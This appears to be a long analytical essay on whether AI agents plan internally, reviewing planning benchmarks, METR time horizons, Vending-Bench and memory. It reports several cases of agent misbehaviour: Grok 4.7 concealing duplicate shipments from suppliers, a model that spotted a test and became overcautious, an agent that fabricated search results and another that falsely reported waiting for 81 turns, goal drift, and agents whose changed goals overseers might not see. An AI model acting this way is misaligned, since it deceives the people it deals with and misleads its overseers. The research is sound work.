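FLARE is a program that tries out several sequences of actions, uses the results to revise its estimate of each first action, takes one real step, and then searches again. On the hardest set of questions, it raised average accuracy across models from 59.8% to 71.8%.

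Success depended heavily on the first step. When the researchers forced every method to begin with the correct link, all performed about equally well, and when they forced them to begin with a trap, all failed. Even FLARE recovered from fewer than a third of its first errors.

These results show that explicit look-ahead helps a model that otherwise judges one step at a time, but not that all reasoning works that way. Wang and colleagues define reasoning as greedy, but a model can write about where two options lead before it chooses. The proof constructs an environment in which a fixed scoring method fails, whereas a language model reads a description of its environment and can score the same action differently in different environments. Its score may also include a guess about the future. Transformers have learned to choose strong chess moves this way, without a search program.

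FLARE also depends on the language model for much of its planning. The program organises the search, but the model proposes actions and compares the candidate sequences. A model that couldn't predict where actions lead would compare them poorly.

Another result from Wang and colleagues fits the notebook reading better than it fits their own conclusion. In ALFWorld, ReAct succeeded 61.3% of the time and ReAct with FLARE 77.8%. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think in writing before acting reached 77.4% without a search program. Wang and colleagues describe such training as planning done in advance and stored in the model's parameters. If so, training can build the ability to plan into the model itself, although this model still wrote its thoughts down.

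### PlanBench and classical planning

Tests with exact rules offer the clearest evidence on whether a model needs an outside planner. Researchers in classical planning define a problem by its starting position, its goal and the conditions and effects of each action, so software can check whether a plan works. PlanBench, a widely used collection of such problems for language models, includes Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. It also includes versions with meaningless names for everything, to test whether a model relies on familiar words.

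Failures on these problems helped to establish the sceptical argument in 2023, and renaming still lowered scores in later tests. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 92% of ordinary Blocksworld puzzles but only 18% when the names were meaningless. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi renamed the relations between blocks in stages and kept the problems otherwise identical. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, although renaming would not have affected a program that worked only from the rules.

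The newest models do much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, much harder than those in PlanBench. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new ones have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked their plans. The comparison included Scorpion Maidu, a leading classical planner, with 30 minutes per problem:

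| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 did well on the small Blocksworld puzzles but solved only three of the 45 large ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of the large ones, so PlanBench's five-block problems are presumably now too easy to be a useful test of the strongest models.

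These results refute the fourth premise as a general claim. No outside program split the goal into steps, stored a task list or searched for a solution, and a general-purpose language model solved more problems than a specialised planner. Gemini probably succeeded partly because it recognised some of the puzzles. In four of the eight kinds of problem, it identified the original puzzle in its written reasoning despite the random names. It never did so in the other four, but still solved nearly as many of those problems as it had before the names were randomised.

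The length of a plan is a poor guide to how much look-ahead it required. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement from there. This can take hundreds of steps, but each one is easy to choose. In Sokoban, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini did best on problems with repetitive solutions, and it solved all 45 problems of one such kind.

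Corrêa and colleagues let the models reason in writing, and Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. The models did the planning, but they could write it out at length, which GPT-6 Astra could not do in the no-CoT tests.

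## Keeping a plan over long tasks

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved its planning puzzles in a single response, with everything it had written still in its context window. An agent that works for many hours usually produces more text than one window can hold, so its plan has to remain available after the text in which the model first wrote it has left the window. The agent program controls what the model can still read. The sceptic's fourth premise, that an outside program holds the plan, is therefore more plausible for long tasks than for puzzles.

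### Where the plan is after several hours

While the work fits in its context window, the model can read the user's request, its own plan and a record of each step. It may also use results it never wrote down, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it kept the answer 491 through a tool call.

When the window is nearly full, the program has to make room. Some programs delete the oldest messages. Others, including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, have the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. Anything the model had worked out without writing it down is then lost, unless the model can work it out again from the summary.

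Many agents also keep a task list or a file of notes outside the context window, which the program can add back to the window later. The unfinished work is a record too. An agent that finds half-written code with two failing tests can often work out what to do next without a list.

A plan that lasts for days normally has to be written out as text each time the model's context window fills. The model usually writes this text itself, and developers can train it to do this well. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across several context windows by condensing its history. If developers score the whole task during such training, they can reward the model for a good summary that leads to success several windows later.

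### How a summary can change a rule

Suppose a company asks an agent to arrange travel for eleven people visiting a client. The client hasn't signed the contract yet, so the company wants tickets it can cancel. The agent spends hours comparing flights, and its context window fills up twice.

| Point in the task | What the model can read about the tickets |
|---|---|
| Start | Book only refundable tickets until the client has signed. Spend no more than £4,000. |
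| After the first summary | Company wants refundable tickets for now. Budget £4,000. |
| After the second summary | Budget £4,000, refundable preferred. |

The first summary leaves out the event that would end the restriction. The second turns the restriction into a preference. The agent then finds that refundable tickets cost £4,600 and non-refundable ones £3,700. At the start, it would have noticed that it could not satisfy both instructions, and it could have asked what to do. Now it buys the cheaper tickets, which is reasonable given the text it has left.

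This agent lost part of its plan, but it planned reasonably with what remained and carried that out without mistakes. The program could have prevented the error by copying the original request into every new window. A restriction that comes up halfway through the work is harder to preserve, because the model or the program has to identify it as something to keep.

An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context window. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that limited its search to new products but later put a renewed one in the basket, even though the restriction was still in the text. Someone who saw only the purchase could not tell whether the agent had failed to apply the restriction or a bad summary had left it out. A larger window would fix only the second problem.

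### METR's time horizons

The research nonprofit METR produces the best-known measure of how long a task agents can complete. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs each model on the tasks in an agent program, usually six times per task. As with the no-CoT time horizon, a fitted curve gives the task length, in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time, but here the model can write out its reasoning and use tools.

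Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated it in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. These are some of the estimates published along the way:

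| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| o3 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About one working week |

The longer estimates are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's task set at the time included 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them (METR, 2026). METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks, and the November update added longer ones.

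Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more dependable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much bigger advance than going from three minutes to 30.

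METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. A one-week horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent kept a plan for a week. But METR's tasks do need continuity. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the agent has to know what it has already tried.

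Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Adapting to mistakes is dynamic planning in the sense used in the sceptic's third premise, so agents evidently do a good deal of it, at least when they can write.

In METR's tests of GPT-5, the content of a task clearly mattered a great deal to whether the agent succeeded. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. These results don't fit well with the idea that plans simply wear out with time, because success would then depend mostly on a task's length.

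The November update also tested work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. An agent that remembers its goal perfectly can still fail at this task, because it has to choose a project worth doing.

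### A simulated year of business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests agents over a much longer series of actions. A model starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, order stock and deal with late deliveries and angry customers. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens on average, enough to fill a 400,000-token context window at least 150 times.

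These are average bank balances at the end of the year, including results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. In the first version of the test, from 2025, every model failed in some runs, misreading delivery schedules, forgetting orders or getting stuck in loops. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the context window filled up, so forgetting was probably not the main cause.

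It also doesn't explain why Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, the model identified the task as a test and treated suppliers and complaints as possible traps. It placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices. Sticking to this overcautious strategy was a failure of planning.

### Why success does not show an internal plan

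The agents in Vending-Bench 2 have tools for taking notes and setting reminders, and their instructions include the goal for the year, which is to maximise the final balance. An agent can do fairly well by checking the stock each morning, reading its notes and ordering what is running low. Each decision requires planning at most a week or two ahead.

Models write down some of their longer-lasting strategies. Andon Labs reports that Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments from suppliers. The model devised the policy and recorded it in notes, where later calls could follow it and anyone reading them could have found it.

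The same uncertainty applies to METR's measurements, which use agent programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A success shows that the model, the program and the text together kept the work on track. Researchers would have to remove the model's notes partway through such a task to find out how much it contributes without them.

Failure is just as hard to interpret. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, models started real businesses with real money. All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89, and sold nothing. Few human founders would make a profit in three days either, so we can learn little from the losses about how long the models can keep a plan.

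### When the plan is supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests execution separately from planning by giving the model the plan. The model receives a list of words, each with a number. On each turn, the prompt lists words to look up, and the model has to add their numbers to a running total. The model doesn't have to decide what to do, so a wrong total is an error in execution.

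LeCun's calculation about accumulating errors applies directly to a task like this. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing n steps without an error when

n = log 0.5 / log p

With p = 0.99, n is about 69 steps, and with p = 0.999, it is about 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a short test, makes the feasible task ten times as long. Rapid growth in time horizons could therefore come largely from more reliable execution, without any new ability to plan.

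In practice, the errors were not independent. Models became less accurate in later turns, and more so when the text contained earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They separated this effect from that of a longer text by inserting errors into the history. Larger models were no less prone to it, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. In a test of how many steps models could carry out in one response, GPT-5 managed more than 1,000, and Claude Sonnet 4 came next with 432.

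Some of what looks like forgetting a plan is the model continuing a pattern of earlier mistakes. Models learn to predict text that resembles what came before, so a history full of mistakes may lead a model to make more of them. This can happen while the plan is still in the context window, and the model may still represent it well.

### Success and failure as tasks grow

In most real tasks, the agent has to do the planning. HORIZON, a set of tests by Wang, Bai and colleagues, measures a task's length by the smallest number of actions that could complete it. Finding and buying headphones might have a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions to do it. A short task therefore doesn't count as long just because the agent keeps failing at it. The researchers then lengthen tasks by adding steps the agent can't skip or by joining several tasks together.

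GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were tested on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. In all four settings, success fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply as subtasks were added. The sharp drop came after very few added subtasks in the website and robot tasks, and later in the database and operating system tasks. So an agent's limit in one setting is a poor guide to its limit in another.

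Errors accumulate over subtasks, so a steep fall doesn't by itself show that the agent is losing its plan. An agent that completes each of ten independent subtasks 90% of the time will complete all ten only 35% of the time. Some of HORIZON's longer tasks are several independent tasks joined together, which METR wouldn't count as one long task.

The causes of failure are more informative. Wang, Bai and colleagues had a language model sort the failed runs into seven categories:

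| Group | Categories | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Arising during the work | Errors in planning, instructions or handling the environment, and build-up of earlier errors | 72.5% |
| Arising from the agent's design | Memory limits, ignored information and false assumptions | 27.5% |

Lost or ignored information therefore accounts for at most 27.5% of the failures, and probably less, since that group also includes false assumptions. Wang, Bai and colleagues say that planning and memory failures both become dominant as tasks grow, and conclude that better base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their evidence doesn't fully support the second claim, because they tested two models that are now well behind the best. The sorting is also uncertain, because a run can belong in several categories and the researchers checked the sorting against human judgement on only 40 runs.

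### Errors that enter early

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems to find where each run first went wrong. In the larger of their two collections, the first error that led to the failure typically came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run.

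In 42% of the runs, the error was a bad decision by an agent that had enough information. In another 26%, the agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had not run. Agents misread or dropped an observation in only 11%. So the original cause was much more often bad planning than lost information.

More often, the agents had the opposite problem and kept using a mistaken belief, as they did in 74 of the 95 runs. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the belief before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. They often tried again or made a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief.

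Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It stuck to its plan for too long. Commitment is one mark of an intention, but an intention also serves to make the world match its content, and the agent's waiting did nothing to bring about what it had planned.

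The two main systems differed in the length of their runs:

| Measure | Magentic-One | CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length of a run | 33 steps | 9 steps |
| Typical distance from error to failure | 18 steps | 5 steps |
| Runs with evidence against the error | 90% | 64% |
| Runs in which something flagged a problem | 41% | 25% |
| Runs that began with a fabrication | 7% | 39% |

In the longer runs, agents had more chances to notice the error, and the program's loop detection raised more alarms, but the agents still failed to recover. The two systems also differ in design, so length is only one possible explanation.

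The outside program caused some failures. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the original collection, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the program then usually printed a final answer that no agent had produced. It would be a mistake to blame the model's planning for these runs.

All 95 runs had failed, so the study can't show how often agents recover from early errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues also did not have people check Claude's classifications. In the runs where they could compare Claude's starting point for an error with one that people had marked, the two were within one step 59% of the time. The study is stronger evidence that early errors persist than it is for the exact shares.

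### Drifting towards another goal

An agent may also keep working competently while its goal changes. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They gave agents a goal in their instructions, then put them in situations that favoured a competing goal. All the models drifted to some degree, but the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

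The original goal remained in the instructions, so the agents had not lost it in a summary. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the text as it got longer. If an agent has spent hours pursuing one goal, the easiest continuation is to keep pursuing it, even after its instructions call for something else. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the agent copies an earlier goal instead of an earlier mistake.

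This result is discouraging for the idea of an internal plan, because a goal held firmly in the model's activations should withstand a long record of other behaviour. But 100,000 tokens is a long stretch over which to keep a goal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model. The experiment shows that goals can drift, but not how quickly they drift in agents of late 2026.

### A whole plan in one chain of thought

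*LongCoT* (2026) removes the agent program almost entirely. Its 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic each have a short question and an answer that software can check. To solve one, a model has to work through a network of interdependent steps, which takes tens to hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. The model has no task list except what it writes itself. When the test came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%.

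Leading models can handle each step on its own, so *LongCoT* attributes the failures to the difficulty of reasoning over many steps. That is probably right, but such reasoning involves both managing the plan and carrying it out. Even with a perfect plan, small errors at each step could add up to a low score. Researchers could separate planning failures from execution errors by giving the model the correct order of steps, as Sinha and colleagues did, and measuring how much the score improves.

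GPT-5 completed 1,000 steps when given the plan, which suggests that managing the plan accounts for a good part of the difficulty. The comparison is loose, since each of those steps involved looking up a number and adding it, which is much easier than a step in a chemistry problem.

### Memory that lasts between sessions

Everything so far assumes that the model's weights stay the same while it works. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares such a model to a skilled person who can't form new memories. That person could follow detailed instructions but would have to solve the same problem again each time it came up. Herd lists three ways to give an agent memory: managing what stays in its context window, searching a store of earlier text for relevant passages, and training it further on what it has learned.

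Deployed systems mostly use the text-based methods. ChatGPT can save facts about a user in a file, which the model mainly edits itself, and since April 2025 it has also drawn on earlier conversations. In the discussion of Herd's post, the writer Gwern concluded that it does this by retrieving passages and summarising the user. His reason was that ChatGPT either had access to a particular fact from another session or did not, whereas extra training would have left vaguer traces. Anthropic has since given Claude a memory of past conversations, and Claude Code reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session.

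With this kind of memory, a written plan can last for months, and people can read, correct or delete it. But the plan may be summarized badly, or the program may fail to retrieve the right passage when the agent needs it.

Further training, by contrast, would store what the agent has learned in the weights. None of the products described above is known to do this for individual users. One commenter on Herd's post gave the practical reason that a company training a separate version for each user could no longer send every request to any free machine.

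If agents did learn this way, the second premise would fail in a much stronger sense than it does now. The same text would no longer give the same activations, since the weights would have changed. A model could settle on a secret word for Hangman, learn it, and still have it after someone deleted every record of the conversation. It could keep a plan the same way. Herd expects such agents to gain new beliefs as well as skills, including beliefs that change what they aim for. An overseer who read all their notes might find no sign of these changes.
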